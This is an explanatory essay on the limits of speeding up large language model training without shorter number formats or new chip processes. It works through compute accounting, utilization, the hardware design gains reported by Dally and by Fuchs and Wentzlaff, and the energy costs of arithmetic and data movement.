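# How much faster can large language model training get without lower precision or a new chip process?

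## What does it mean to hold precision and process fixed, and how is training speed counted?

A large language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Training sets its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers that its output depends on. Computers process trillions of short text fragments, called tokens, and adjust the parameters slightly after each batch to improve the predictions. Training the largest models keeps thousands of specialised chips busy for months. Training speed therefore limits how large a model a laboratory can afford to train and how soon the model is ready.

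Chips have become much faster at training models over the past decade, partly because they calculate with shorter numbers and partly because manufacturers fit more transistors into each square millimetre. Both routes seem to have limits. Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures*, list number formats that run from 32 bits down to 4, and a 4-bit number can take only 16 values. New manufacturing generations still help, but by less than they used to. Forecasts of AI progress nevertheless tend to extend the trend. To estimate how soon training would reach certain physical limits, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, assumed that the computation in the largest runs would keep growing 4.2-fold a year. Some of that growth comes from buying more chips, which can continue for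 a while without better ones. It is much less clear how much of the rest could continue if number formats and manufacturing stayed the same.

### What a training run computes

Training consists of one step, repeated about a million times. In the forward pass, the chips run a batch of tokens through the model's layers and compute a probability for every possible next token. The loss is a single number that measures the error in these probabilities, given the tokens that actually came next. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is how much a small change in each parameter would change the loss. Finally, the weight update moves every parameter a small distance in the direction that lowers the loss.

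Almost all of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication. A layer's parameters are stored in large matrices, and the layer processes a token by multiplying the list of numbers that represents it by those matrices. In Llama 3.1 405B, the 405-billion-parameter model Meta described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), that list has 16,384 entries, and it expands to 53,248 in the wider layers inside the model. A single matrix that converts one width to the other needs 872 million multiply-adds per token (a multiply-add is one multiplication followed by one addition into a running sum). The simple function that follows processes each of the 53,248 numbers once. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph note that, in general, the amount of arithmetic in the matrix products grows with the product of the two widths, while the amount in element-by-element operations grows only with the widths themselves.

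The weight update is cheap for a different reason, which is that it happens once per batch. Meta's batches held up to 16 million tokens, so the two passes spent close to 100 million operations on each parameter for the dozen or two that the update needed. (A small share of the arithmetic can still take up a noticeable share of the time, if it involves moving a lot of data.)

This makes the total easy to estimate. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training tokens and C for the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), the rule is

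C = 6ND

The factor of 6 is the number of FLOP per parameter per token. In the forward pass, each parameter enters one multiply-add per token, which counts as two FLOP. The backward pass adds four more, because each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two of the same size in the backward pass. One computes the gradient for the layer's inputs, which is passed back to the layer before it, and the other computes the gradient used to update the weights. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion = 3.79 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta's own figure is 3.8 × 10²⁵.

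For mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, N usually counts only the parameters active for a given token. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on curating multilingual training data, follows this convention. One model it lists, Trinity Large, has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active, so counting all of them would overstate its training computation by a factor of about 31.

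6ND also leaves out the part of attention that compares each token with the others in its sequence, because those multiplications involve no parameters. In NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 405B 25.02 (DGXC Benchmarking)*, a recipe for measuring training speed, the fuller count is 2.17 × 10¹⁶ FLOP for a sequence of 8,192 tokens, about 9% above 6ND. Most of the difference comes from these comparisons. By the same formula, at 131,072 tokens the comparisons alone would take more FLOP than everything 6ND includes. Because the comparisons' share of the computation grows with sequence length, Meta kept long sequences for the final stages of training, which covered about 800 billion tokens.

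### The chip, the number format and the process node

Meta trained the model on NVIDIA's H100, which has the parts that matter in any AI chip. Matrix units, which NVIDIA calls tensor cores, do the arithmetic, each multiplying small blocks of matrices in one instruction. The H100 has 528 of them, spread over 132 processors (NVIDIA, 2022). A little fast memory, the SRAM, sits close to them, with 256 kilobytes in each processor and a shared cache of 50 megabytes. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the chip hold 80 gigabytes and, by NVIDIA's specification, deliver 3.35 terabytes a second. Links carry data to other chips at 900 gigabytes a second within a server and much more slowly between servers. Training needs these links because the model does not fit on one chip. At two bytes each, its 405 billion parameters fill 810 gigabytes, ten times the memory of one H100. Training must also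 store gradients and intermediate results, and NVIDIA gives 576 chips as the minimum for training the full model with its recipe. Memory is also slow relative to arithmetic. In the time HBM takes to deliver one byte, the matrix units can perform roughly 295 operations on 16-bit numbers, so they stay busy only if the chip uses every number it fetches many times, which large matrix products make possible.

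Precision means the number format in which the chip multiplies. A floating-point format has a sign bit, exponent bits that set its range, and mantissa bits that set how finely it can separate neighbouring values. BF16, the 16-bit format common in training, has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits. NVIDIA offers two 8-bit formats, one with 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits, the other with 5 and 2. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the storage and doubles the H100's peak rate. Training runs mix formats. Meta, for example, reported its speed against the BF16 peak but added up gradients in 32 bits to keep training stable. So "fixed precision" here means that the inputs to the large multiplications keep their format, even if the format of the surrounding sums changes.

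A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing. TSMC makes NVIDIA's H100 on a process it calls 4N, and made the H100's predecessor, the A100, on one called N7, or "7 nm". Such names once corresponded roughly to a dimension of the transistor, but they have long been only labels. The H100, for example, has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimetres, so each takes up about 10,000 square nanometres on average, equivalent to a square with sides of 100 nanometres rather than 4. A new node changes the density of the transistors, the energy they take to switch and the speed at which they can switch. Holding the process fixed means holding these three constant. Designers can still arrange the same transistors differently, and much of the remaining gain per chip depends on this.

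### One identity for the training time

With these quantities in hand, the duration of a run is

time = C / (chips × peak throughput × utilization)

Peak throughput is the rate one chip would reach if all its arithmetic units worked in every clock cycle. Utilization, or model FLOP utilization (MFU), is the fraction of the chips' combined peak throughput that goes to useful operations. The formula is true by definition, because utilization is defined as the value that makes its two sides equal. Any proposal for faster training therefore has to change at least one of the four quantities.

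| Change | What it acts on | With precision and process fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter number format | Peak throughput | Ruled out |
| Finer manufacturing process | Peak throughput | Ruled out |
| More matrix units from the same silicon | Peak throughput | Open |
| Software that keeps the units busy | Utilization | Open |
| Larger cluster | Number of chips | Open |
| Fewer multiplications for the same training | C | Open |
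| Better model design, data or training method | C for a given quality | Open |

The rows are not independent, though. Moving from 16 to 8 bits doubles the H100's peak speed, but in NVIDIA's benchmark on 576 chips it shortened a training step only from 17.5 to 11.0 seconds, a factor of 1.6, because utilization also fell.

MFU also depends on which operations count as useful. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) uses a formula closely related to the identity, taken from the training software Megatron-LM, with 8 in place of 6. The extra two FLOP come from a second forward pass, which many systems run during the backward pass to avoid storing every intermediate result. MFU excludes this repeated work, so a machine that performed all eight operations at peak speed would score 75%. Meta did without this recomputation for sequences of 8,000 tokens,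 which is part of the reason to compare runs by MFU rather than by how busy the chips look.

Llama 3.1 405B makes a convenient yardstick, since Meta published nearly everything the identity requires. It used up to 16,384 H100s. For the peak, NVIDIA's product page lists 1,979 trillion FLOP per second in BF16, with an asterisk. That asterisk is worth a factor of two: in the datasheet NVIDIA explains that the marked figures assume sparsity, a feature that skips multiplications when zeros occur in the weights in a regular pattern. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model and has no such pattern, so the figure to use is 989 trillion, the same one that NVIDIA uses in its benchmark. Then

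3.8 × 10²⁵ / (16,384 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 2.35 million seconds, or about 27 days.

Using the fuller operation count instead of 6ND would give 29 or 30 days, so the last digit depends on which count is used. But no arrangement of the same work on the same chips, in the same number format, could finish much sooner.

The real run took far longer. Meta's model card, as reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, lists 30.84 million GPU-hours for training the 405B model, which is 78 days if all 16,384 chips worked throughout. They probably did not, as Meta also lists a stage on 8,192. On these numbers, the chips did useful work at about 35% of their peak speed. That is reasonably consistent with the 38–43% that Meta measured while the job was running, allowing for interruptions. Duan and colleagues, among others, give the duration as 54 days, which seems to come from a 54-day window in which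 Meta counted hardware failures. The identity is enough to reject that figure, because finishing in 54 days on 16,384 chips would have required an average utilization of 50%, above anything that Meta reported for the run.

### Four meanings of "faster"

Faster training means different things to different people. A chip designer usually means more arithmetic per chip, measured in FLOP per second. A power company cares about arithmetic per joule. An H100 at its BF16 peak and its rated 700 watts performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP per joule, so the chips in the ideal 27-day run would consume around 7.5 gigawatt-hours, not counting cooling and the building's other equipment. A laboratory in a race cares about elapsed time. A researcher who works on training methods may mean using less computation to train a model of the same quality, which need not involve any change in the hardware.

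These measures can move in opposite directions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that when Meta went from 8,192 chips to 16,384 with the same number of tokens per batch, the rate on each chip fell from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP per second. Training became 1.86 times faster in elapsed time but 7% slower per chip. It probably also did slightly less work per joule, since a waiting chip still draws power. Lowering the clock speed has roughly the opposite effect, because each operation takes less energy but each chip performs fewer operations per second.

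Meta's new tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, is an example of the last meaning. On a sample of English, it raised the average token length from 3.17 characters to 3.94, so the same text needed about 20% fewer tokens and, by 6ND, about 20% less computation. If the resulting model is as good, the training run is shorter and uses less energy. Measuring only FLOP per second would miss this saving. Multiplying speedup claims from different fields also requires care. Doubling peak throughput and halving C make training four times faster only if utilization stays the same and the model is equally good.

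### Amdahl's law

Speeding up one part of a job leaves the rest as it was. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel machines in 1967, and in its general form the law says that if a part which takes a fraction p of the time becomes s times faster, the whole becomes faster by

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a training step takes ten seconds, eight for matrix multiplication and two for everything else. Doubling the speed of the matrix units shortens the step to six seconds, a speedup of 1.67 times. Making them ten times as fast shortens it to 2.8 seconds, a speedup of about 3.6 times. Even with infinitely fast matrix units, the step would still take two seconds, so improving them alone can't make it more than five times faster. Speeding up one part can make the whole step ten times faster only if that part originally took more than 90% of the time.

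The law assumes that the parts run one after the other, but training systems are designed to overlap them where possible. NVIDIA designed the H100 to move data while it calculates. If a step involves eight seconds of arithmetic and five seconds of data movement, and the two overlap perfectly, it takes eight seconds. Doubling the speed of the arithmetic shortens the step only to five seconds, because the data movement still takes that long, and further doubling doesn't shorten it at all. Overlap therefore hides the slower-improving part only until that part takes longer than the other. Data movement has been the slower-improving part for some time. In Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), which covers 47 AI chips from 2010 to 2023, peak arithmetic speed at 32 bits doubled every 2.3 years and memory bandwidth only about every four. A design that gets more multiplications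 from the same silicon would need memory and links that improve at least as fast, or much of the gain would be lost to waiting for data.

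## How much of the past speedup came from shorter numbers and finer processes?

NVIDIA's K20X, from 2012, could perform at most 3.94 trillion operations a second. About ten years later, the H100 reached 4,000 trillion. In *Hardware for Deep Learning*, NVIDIA's chief scientist, Bill Dally (2023), attributes about 16x of this thousandfold gain to shorter number formats, 12.5x to instructions that do more arithmetic at once, 2.5x to finer manufacturing and 2x to sparsity. *DL Efficiency Through Technology* (Dally, 2024) extends the comparison to the B200, from NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell. The B200 can calculate with 4-bit numbers and has two large pieces of silicon, or dies, in one package.

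| Source of the gain | K20X to H100 | K20X to B200 | With format and process fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats | 16x | 32x | Excluded |
| Finer manufacturing | 2.5x | 3x | Excluded |
| Complex instructions | 12.5x | 12.5x | Remains |
| Sparsity | 2x | 2x | Remains, for sparse models only |
| Second die | – | 2x | Remains, as extra silicon |
| Product | 1,000x | 4,800x | 25x, then 50x |

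Most training can't use the full 25x or 50x gain. Sparsity doesn't speed up a dense model such as Llama 3.1 405B, and the second die doubles the silicon without making either die faster. Removing these two factors leaves 12.5x in both versions. By Dally's accounting, the whole speedup from the H100 to the B200 came from the number format, the process and the extra die.

These are a vendor's peak rates for inference (running a finished model), and they use 32-bit numbers for the K20X, 8-bit for the H100 and 4-bit for the B200. The H100's peak for dense BF16 training is 989 trillion operations per second, so the gain for training over the same decade was about 250-fold. Dally says speed rose 5,000x up to the B200 and efficiency rose 1,250x, which implies that the B200 draws about four times as much power as the 2012 chip. He said in a lecture in Singapore that "we kind of cheated a little bit"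 by counting two dies as one chip (Dally (2026), in the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*).

### Another way to split the gain

The credit manufacturing deserves depends on the measure. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture, Dally said he used performance per watt. He added that the spacing of a chip's metal wires, which he thinks is the dimension that matters, shrank by a factor of slightly less than three between 28 nm and 4 nm, although the process names suggest a factor of seven. But a finer process also gives designers more transistors. The K20X had 7.1 billion and the H100 has 80 billion, on a die only 45% larger. By transistor count, manufacturing deserves credit for far more than 2.5x.

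The H100's own rates suggest a different split. Epoch AI found that the H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit formats, and 30 times as fast in 8-bit integers, as it is in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which doesn't use the matrix units. Its ordinary 32-bit rate is therefore about 67 trillion operations per second, or 17 times the K20X's. That 17x came mostly from more transistors, higher clock speeds, a larger die and three times the power, and none of it came from shorter numbers, matrix units or sparsity. The rise from 67 trillion to 4,000 trillion is another factor of 60. If numbers a quarter as long account for 4x of that and sparsity for 2x, about 7.5x is left for the matrix units.

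The two splits give very different values for number formats. Dally's 16x for the move from 32 bits to 8 is based on energy. A multiplier combines every bit of one number with every bit of the other, so halving the length of both saves roughly three quarters of the energy, but NVIDIA's chips only double their rate when the numbers get half as long. This disagreement matters less for the design gain, the speedup that remains when format and process stay fixed, which is 12.5x in one split and 7.5x in the other.

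The 17x is also roughly on the long-run trend. In *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, Rahman estimates that 16-bit performance has grown 36% a year, which would be about 22-fold in a decade. So chips have kept getting faster at a fixed precision. But Rahman credits growing transistor counts and other manufacturing improvements as well as specialised design, so we can't infer much from the trend about how fast chips would improve if manufacturing stood still.

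### Why matrix instructions help only once

Before a processor can do arithmetic, it has to fetch an instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it needs. With scalar instructions, it repeats these steps for every multiply-add. NVIDIA first added an instruction that performs four multiply-adds. Then, in 2017, its Volta generation introduced an instruction that multiplies two 4×4 matrices and adds the product to a third. This takes 64 multiply-adds, and the processor fetches and decodes only one instruction for all of them.

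The matrix unit also needs to fetch fewer numbers. Run separately, 64 multiply-adds need two factors each, or 128 in total. Multiplying two 4×4 matrices takes the same 64 multiply-adds, but the matrices have only 32 entries between them, and the unit uses each entry four times. In general, multiplying two n×n matrices needs 2/n inputs per multiply-add. Larger blocks keep helping, but each doubling of n saves only half as many inputs per multiply-add as the previous one.

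Dally estimates that this overhead once took about 20 times as much energy as a single 16-bit multiply-add, and puts it at about 11% on the GPUs that NVIDIA ships today. By Amdahl's law, eliminating the rest would save only about a tenth of the energy, so designers can't repeat the earlier gain.

In Dally's chip-by-chip figures, the 16-bit peak rose from 21.2 trillion operations per second on the P100 (Pascal generation) to 125 trillion on the V100 (Volta generation), a factor of 5.9. Dally classes both chips as 16 nm. The next chip in his series, from the Turing generation and also 16 nm, reached 261 trillion. But that figure is for 8-bit integers, so the shorter format accounts for practically all of the increase.

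### Chips that share a process

Comparing chips made on the same process is a more direct test, because manufacturing can't explain much of the difference between them. The table below uses the manufacturers' specifications to compare four such pairs, each in a single number format and without sparsity. The last column divides the gain in peak throughput by the increases in die area and clock speed, to estimate how much more arithmetic the designers got from each square millimetre per clock cycle.

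| Chips | Process and format | Peak (trillion FLOP/s) | Die area (mm²) | Clock (GHz) | Power (W) | Gain left after area and clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kepler K20X → Maxwell M40 | 28 nm, FP32 | 3.94 → 6.84 | 561 → 601 | 0.73 → 1.11 | 235 → 250 | 1.07x |
| Pascal P100 → Volta V100 | 16 nm class, FP16 | 21.2 → 125 | 610 → 815 | 1.48 → 1.53 | 300 → 300 | 4.3x |
| Google TPU v2 → TPU v3 | 16 nm, BF16 | 46 → 123 | under 611 → under 648 | 0.70 → 0.94 | 280 → 450 | about 1.9x |
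| Hopper H100 → one die of Blackwell B200 | 4 nm class, BF16 | 989 → 1,125 | 814 → at most 858 | 1.83 → about 1.85 | 700 → 500 | about 1.1x |

Maxwell's peak arithmetic rate was 1.74 times Kepler's, and nearly all of the increase came from a faster clock. Part of the difference arises because the M40's peak is calculated at its highest boost speed, while the K20X had a fixed clock. Still, power rose by only 6%, so Maxwell did about 1.6 times as much arithmetic per joule at its peak. NVIDIA also freed chip area for other things by cutting back the units for 64-bit arithmetic, which graphics and deep learning hardly need, but this is another saving that designers can't repeat.

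Volta is the exception in the table, because it introduced the matrix units. Its die was a third larger than Pascal's, which accounts for part of the 5.9x, but a factor of 4.3 remains after correcting for area and clock. (TSMC calls Volta's process 12 nm. It is a refinement of the 16 nm process, and may have contributed a little.)

Version 2 of Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) already had two matrix units. For version 3, Google doubled that to four, on a die that seems to have grown by only about 6%, and raised the clock by a third. Peak speed rose 2.7-fold, but power rose 1.6-fold, so the gain per joule was only about 1.7x and some of the extra speed came from running a hotter chip. The doubling of the matrix units is more encouraging, because it suggests that much of TPU v2's area went to something other than multiplication and that Google found a way to use it better without a new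 process.

Design improvements added much less speed between Hopper and Blackwell. Each Blackwell die has a BF16 peak only 14% above the H100's, and the die may be up to 5% larger. (NVIDIA describes both dies as the largest possible, and lithography machines can expose about 858 square millimetres at once.) Dally's slides give a somewhat higher ratio of 1.25x per die, based on 10,000 trillion FP8 operations per second for the pair of dies and 4,000 trillion for the H100, but that seems to refer to a version with a higher power limit. Efficiency improved more than speed. At its rated 1,000 watts, the B200 does about 1.6 times as much BF16 arithmetic per joule as the H100. Some of these gains may come from the manufacturing process rather than the design, because Blackwell uses a refined version of Hopper's process. However, NVIDIA used some of the die area for 4-bit arithmetic, and a die designed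 only for BF16 might have done better.

### The accelerator wall

Two computer architects at Princeton, Adi Fuchs and David Wentzlaff, studied the same problem for specialised chips in general. Fuchs and Wentzlaff (2019), in *The Accelerator Wall*, define a chip's specialization return as

specialization return = gain in performance / gain expected from the transistors alone

Suppose a new chip is four times as fast as an old one, with twice as many transistors that each switch 1.5 times as fast. The transistors alone should have made it three times as fast, so the specialization return is 4/3, or about 1.33.

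To estimate the expected gain, Fuchs and Wentzlaff collected datasheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs. They used these to build a model that predicts a chip's physical potential, whatever program it runs, from its process, size, clock and power limit. The model includes the power limit because a large modern chip can't switch all its transistors at once without overheating. In the model, an 800-square-millimetre chip at 5 nm has about 1,000 times the throughput of a small 45 nm chip, but an 800-watt limit reduces this to about 300 times.

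They then applied the model to four kinds of work. They compared frame rates in 24 video games and found that GPUs had become 13 to 16 times as fast across several generations, with a specialization return of only 1.0 to 1.6. Bitcoin mining chips improved about 600-fold per square millimetre, and better transistors alone explained about a 300-fold improvement. The large specialization gain had come earlier, when miners moved from general-purpose processors to dedicated chips. The best video decoding chips were up to 64 times as fast as the oldest one, but their specialization return had fallen below one.

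Neural networks did better, with specialization returns on reprogrammable chips called FPGAs rising by up to six times within a few years, although the fastest designs were ahead mainly because they used more of the chip. Fuchs and Wentzlaff expected these gains to level off as the field matured. They later wrote in a summary for SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architecture, that this is because there are only so many ways to map a fixed computation onto a fixed number of transistors, and designers can't gain twice from the same one.

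A rough version of their calculation works for NVIDIA's AI chips. Dividing a chip's dense 16-bit operations per clock cycle by its number of transistors removes the effects of clock speed and transistor count.

| Chip | Transistors (billion) | 16-bit operations per cycle | Operations per transistor (P100 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 15.3 | 14,336 | 1.0 |
| V100 (2017) | 21.1 | 81,920 | 4.1 |
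| A100 (2020) | 54.2 | 221,184 | 4.4 |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 540,672 | 7.2 |
| B200 (2024) | 208 | about 1,212,000 | 6.2 |

Volta's matrix units quadrupled the arithmetic per transistor in one generation. Over the next three generations, it rose by only another 50%. With the H100, NVIDIA doubled the arithmetic that each matrix unit does per cycle, and arithmetic per transistor rose about 1.65-fold. It fell somewhat with the B200, probably because NVIDIA used the transistors for shorter formats and for other parts of the chip. The overall pattern looks like Bitcoin mining, where a new kind of hardware brought a large gain and later designs brought small ones. This calculation is cruder than Fuchs and Wentzlaff's, since it leaves out power limits and improvements in memory and links.

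Fuchs and Wentzlaff also projected how much improvement was left. They assumed 5 nm would be the last process and extrapolated from the best chips in each field to that point. For GPU graphics, they projected further gains of 1.4 to 2.5 times in performance and 1.4 to 1.7 times in energy efficiency. For neural networks on FPGAs, they projected gains of 2.1 to 3.4 times in performance.

These projections have not held up well. They assumed 5 nm would be the last process, but manufacturers have already moved on to 3 nm. The GPU projection also assumed a power limit of 345 watts, about half of what the H100 draws. That projection was for video games, so AI chips are not quite a fair test of it, but the 47-fold rise in dense 16-bit peak from the P100 to the H100 is hard to ignore. The paper's more general claim, that specialization helps mostly when designers first adopt a new kind of hardware,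 fits the later chips much better.

### What shorter numbers and finer processes may still give

NVIDIA has moved quickly to shorter number formats. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (Hao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists 16-bit matrix units from Volta onwards, 8-bit floating point from Hopper and 4-bit from Blackwell. They can't get much shorter. NVFP4, NVIDIA's 4-bit format, stores an extra 8-bit scaling factor for every 16 numbers, so each number takes 4.5 bits. A 2-bit format with the same scaling would take 2.5 bits, which would cut storage by a factor of 1.8 but leave each number with only four possible values before scaling.

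Even the step from 8 bits to 4 less than doubles the speed. NVIDIA's *How to Optimize Transformer-Based Models for Low-Precision Training* describes a benchmark of the matrix products in a 15-billion-parameter model, run on a Blackwell chip called the B300. MXFP8, an 8-bit format, was 1.54 times as fast as BF16, and NVFP4, a 4-bit format, was 2.69 times as fast, which makes NVFP4 about 1.75 times as fast as MXFP8. Converting numbers to the shorter format, which the chip has to do at every step, took away much of the potential gain. Without the conversion, NVFP4 would have been 4.01 times as fast as BF16.

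Smaller models gain less because they do less arithmetic relative to the time spent converting numbers between formats. For a model with 5 billion parameters, NVIDIA's *GEMM Speedups Across Precisions* (GEMM means general matrix multiplication) reports speedups of 1.44x for MXFP8 and 2.03x for NVFP4, making the 4-bit format only 1.4 times as fast as MXFP8. The advantage of NVFP4 also depends on which 8-bit method it is compared with. NVIDIA's fastest 8-bit method, which sets its scaling factors from earlier steps, reached 1.74x on the larger model and 1.61x on the smaller one. NVFP4 was 1.55 times as fast as that method on the larger model and 1.26 times as fast on the smaller one.

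These times cover only matrix products, and a training step includes other work. If matrix products take 80% of an 8-bit training step, then by Amdahl's law, making them 1.26 to 1.75 times as fast makes the whole step 1.2 to 1.5 times as fast. That is probably a reasonable estimate of the further speedup available from 4-bit training on this hardware, provided the resulting model is as good.

Manufacturing may have more room to improve, though the estimates are less certain. *Predicting GPU Performance*, an older forecast by Epoch AI, uses data on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. It predicts peak performance in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, without matrix units, from only the process size and the number of cores. Epoch extended both trends until transistors could shrink no further, somewhere between about 0.7 and 3 nm, and until each core had as few transistors as seemed practical.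 The median dates for reaching these limits were 2030 and 2033. Performance would then level off at between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

The fastest chip for 32-bit arithmetic in Epoch's 2023 hardware data, NVIDIA's L40, had a peak of about 9 × 10¹³ operations per second, already close to the lower end of that range. The forecast therefore allows a 1.1-fold to 11-fold improvement over the L40, including any gain from adding more cores.

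Another problem is that Epoch set the limit by applying a physical minimum size to process names, reasoning that the names had closely tracked the transistor's smallest dimension in the past. But by Dally's account, wire spacing shrank less than half as much as the names suggest. A "1 nm" process could therefore be some way from the physical limit, and could also bring a smaller gain than the historical trend implies. Epoch notes that the model leaves out stacked chips, doesn't treat heat explicitly, and assumes transistors keep shrinking at the pace of the previous 15 years.

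Dally is more optimistic about the hardware as a whole. In his 2024 talk, he expected a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined. He didn't say how much each would contribute, so it's unclear how much of that gain would remain if the number format stayed fixed.

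## How much energy must each multiply-add take?

How much of that tenfold gain would survive at a fixed number format depends on where a chip's energy goes. A chip turns practically all the electricity it draws into heat, and its cooling and power supply limit how much it can draw. Its speed therefore follows from

operations per second = watts / joules per operation

The H100 has a power limit of 700 watts, so at its peak BF16 speed it can use at most 0.71 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule) per FLOP, or 1.4 pJ per multiply-add. If NVIDIA doubled the number of matrix units and changed nothing else, the chip would need up to 1,400 watts to run them all at full speed. With a 700-watt limit and the same clock and voltage, it could keep only half of them busy.

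This limit used to matter less, because each new manufacturing process lowered the voltage as well as the size of the transistors, and the energy per operation fell quickly. *Computing's Energy Problem (and what we can do about it)* (Horowitz, 2014) argues that when voltage scaling ended, power replaced the number of transistors as the main limit on performance. A data centre with a fixed electricity supply is limited in the same way. *NVIDIA touts Blackwell's AI efficiency gains in racks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that NVIDIA now presents performance per watt as a defining measure of data-centre economics, although NVIDIA's figures are for serving finished models, not for training.

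### The price of arithmetic and memory

Horowitz estimated the energy of basic operations on a 45 nm process. Dally still uses these figures, in picojoules:

| Operation at 45 nm | 8-bit integer | 32-bit integer | 16-bit floating point | 32-bit floating point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Multiplication | 0.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 3.7 |

Making integers four times as long raises the energy needed to multiply them about 16-fold, but the energy needed to add them only about threefold. A 16-bit multiply-add with a 32-bit running sum takes roughly 2.0 pJ, of which the multiplication takes 1.1 pJ and the addition 0.9 pJ.

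Reading from memory takes much more energy than a multiply-add. Reading 32 bits from an 8-kilobyte SRAM takes 5 pJ, compared with about 50 pJ from a few megabytes of SRAM elsewhere on the chip and 640 pJ from DRAM. One DRAM read therefore uses as much energy as 320 multiply-adds.

The H100's budget of 1.4 pJ per multiply-add is less than the 2.0 pJ that the arithmetic alone would take at 45 nm, so the 45 nm figures need adjusting. *Ten Lessons From Three Generations Shaped Google's TPUv4i* (Jouppi, Yoon and colleagues, 2021) updates them to 7 nm. According to a summary by Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, the energy per operation fell 2.6-fold on average from 45 nm to 7 nm. The energy of an SRAM read fell only 1.3- to 2.4-fold. That of a DRAM read fell 6.3-fold, but much of that gain seems to come from better packaging. Dividing 2.0 pJ by 2.6 gives about 0.77 pJ for a 16-bit multiply-add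 at 7 nm.

### Where the H100's 1.4 picojoules go

If each multiply-add took 0.77 pJ, arithmetic would use 54% of the H100's power budget. If everything else on the chip used no power, the chip could do about 1.8 times as much arithmetic within the same budget.

Arithmetic's true share of the energy budget is probably lower. The H100's process is finer than 7 nm, and a BF16 multiplier is smaller than one for the 16-bit format in Horowitz's table, because BF16 has three fewer mantissa bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) lists about 0.15 pJ for a 16-bit FLOP on modern hardware, or 0.30 pJ for a multiply-add. (CMOS is the type of transistor circuit in nearly all digital chips.) Arithmetic would then take 21% of the budget, and the ceiling on the speedup would be 4.7 times. The range from 1.8 to 4.7 is wide because the estimates come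 from different processes and circuits, and neither is a measurement of the H100's multipliers.

Some of the remaining energy goes to HBM. Ho and colleagues estimate that a DRAM access takes about 5 pJ per bit. At the H100's full memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes a second, that comes to 134 watts, or 19% of the chip's power. Large matrix products don't need the full bandwidth all the time, so the average in training should be lower.

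Moving data through wires takes another large part of the energy. According to Dally (2023), in *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware*, moving one bit one millimetre across a chip takes about 0.1 pJ. Moving a 16-bit number that far therefore takes 1.6 pJ, more than the budget for a whole multiply-add. Dally estimates that a request from the far side of a GPU die travels 48 millimetres there and back. Moving a 16-bit number that distance takes 77 pJ, the budget for 54 multiply-adds.

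Reading from even a small memory right beside the arithmetic units takes too much energy if the chip uses each number only once. At Dally's 0.05 pJ per bit, reading two 16-bit inputs takes 1.6 pJ. To stay within its energy budget, the chip must use each number many times after fetching it. Google's TPUs do this with a systolic array, a grid of multipliers in which each cell passes its numbers to its neighbours. Jouppi (2025), in *Architectures for the AI Era*, says that a 256×256 grid uses fetched data more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

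Chips could still use somewhat less energy to move data without a new process. One way is to reorder the multiplications so that numbers stay close to where the chip needs them next. *Deep Learning Hardware* (Dally, 2022) reports that an experimental NVIDIA design tool improved energy efficiency by 43% this way on ResNet-50, an image-recognition network. That gain is relative to a simpler order, and a current GPU may already have part of it.

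Another way is to change the circuits that drive the wires. Dally describes a 16 nm test circuit that reuses some of the charge on a wire, and estimates a fourfold energy saving. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 measurement in which wires accounted for about half of a processor's switching power. If that still holds, making all the wires four times as efficient would make the whole chip 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as efficient. In practice the gain would be smaller, since many of those wires are short connections inside the multipliers, where this kind of circuit wouldn't help much.

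### What programmability costs

A GPU also spends energy handling instructions, an overhead that matrix units greatly reduced. Dally estimates this overhead at 30 pJ per instruction on a 45 nm process. The table combines his energy figures with operation counts from an earlier version of the comparison (Dally 2019, in *The Future of Computing*).

| Instruction | Multiply-adds | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead (pJ) | Total per multiply-add (pJ) | Most that removing the overhead could save |
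|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-precision, scalar | 1 | 1.5 | 30 | 31.5 | 21x |
| Half-precision, four at once | 4 | 6 | 30 | 9.0 | 6x |
| Half-precision matrix | 64 | 110 | 30 | 2.2 | 1.27x |
| 8-bit integer matrix | 512 | 160 | 30 | 0.37 | 1.19x |

Dally gives the overhead as 2000% for the scalar instruction, 22% for the half-precision matrix instruction and 16% for the 8-bit one. These percentages seem to have different bases. The 2000% is relative to the arithmetic energy, but the 22% and 16% fit the overhead's share of the total (30 out of 140 pJ, and 30 out of 190 pJ). Relative to the arithmetic energy, the overhead is 27% for the half-precision matrix instruction and 19% for the 8-bit one.

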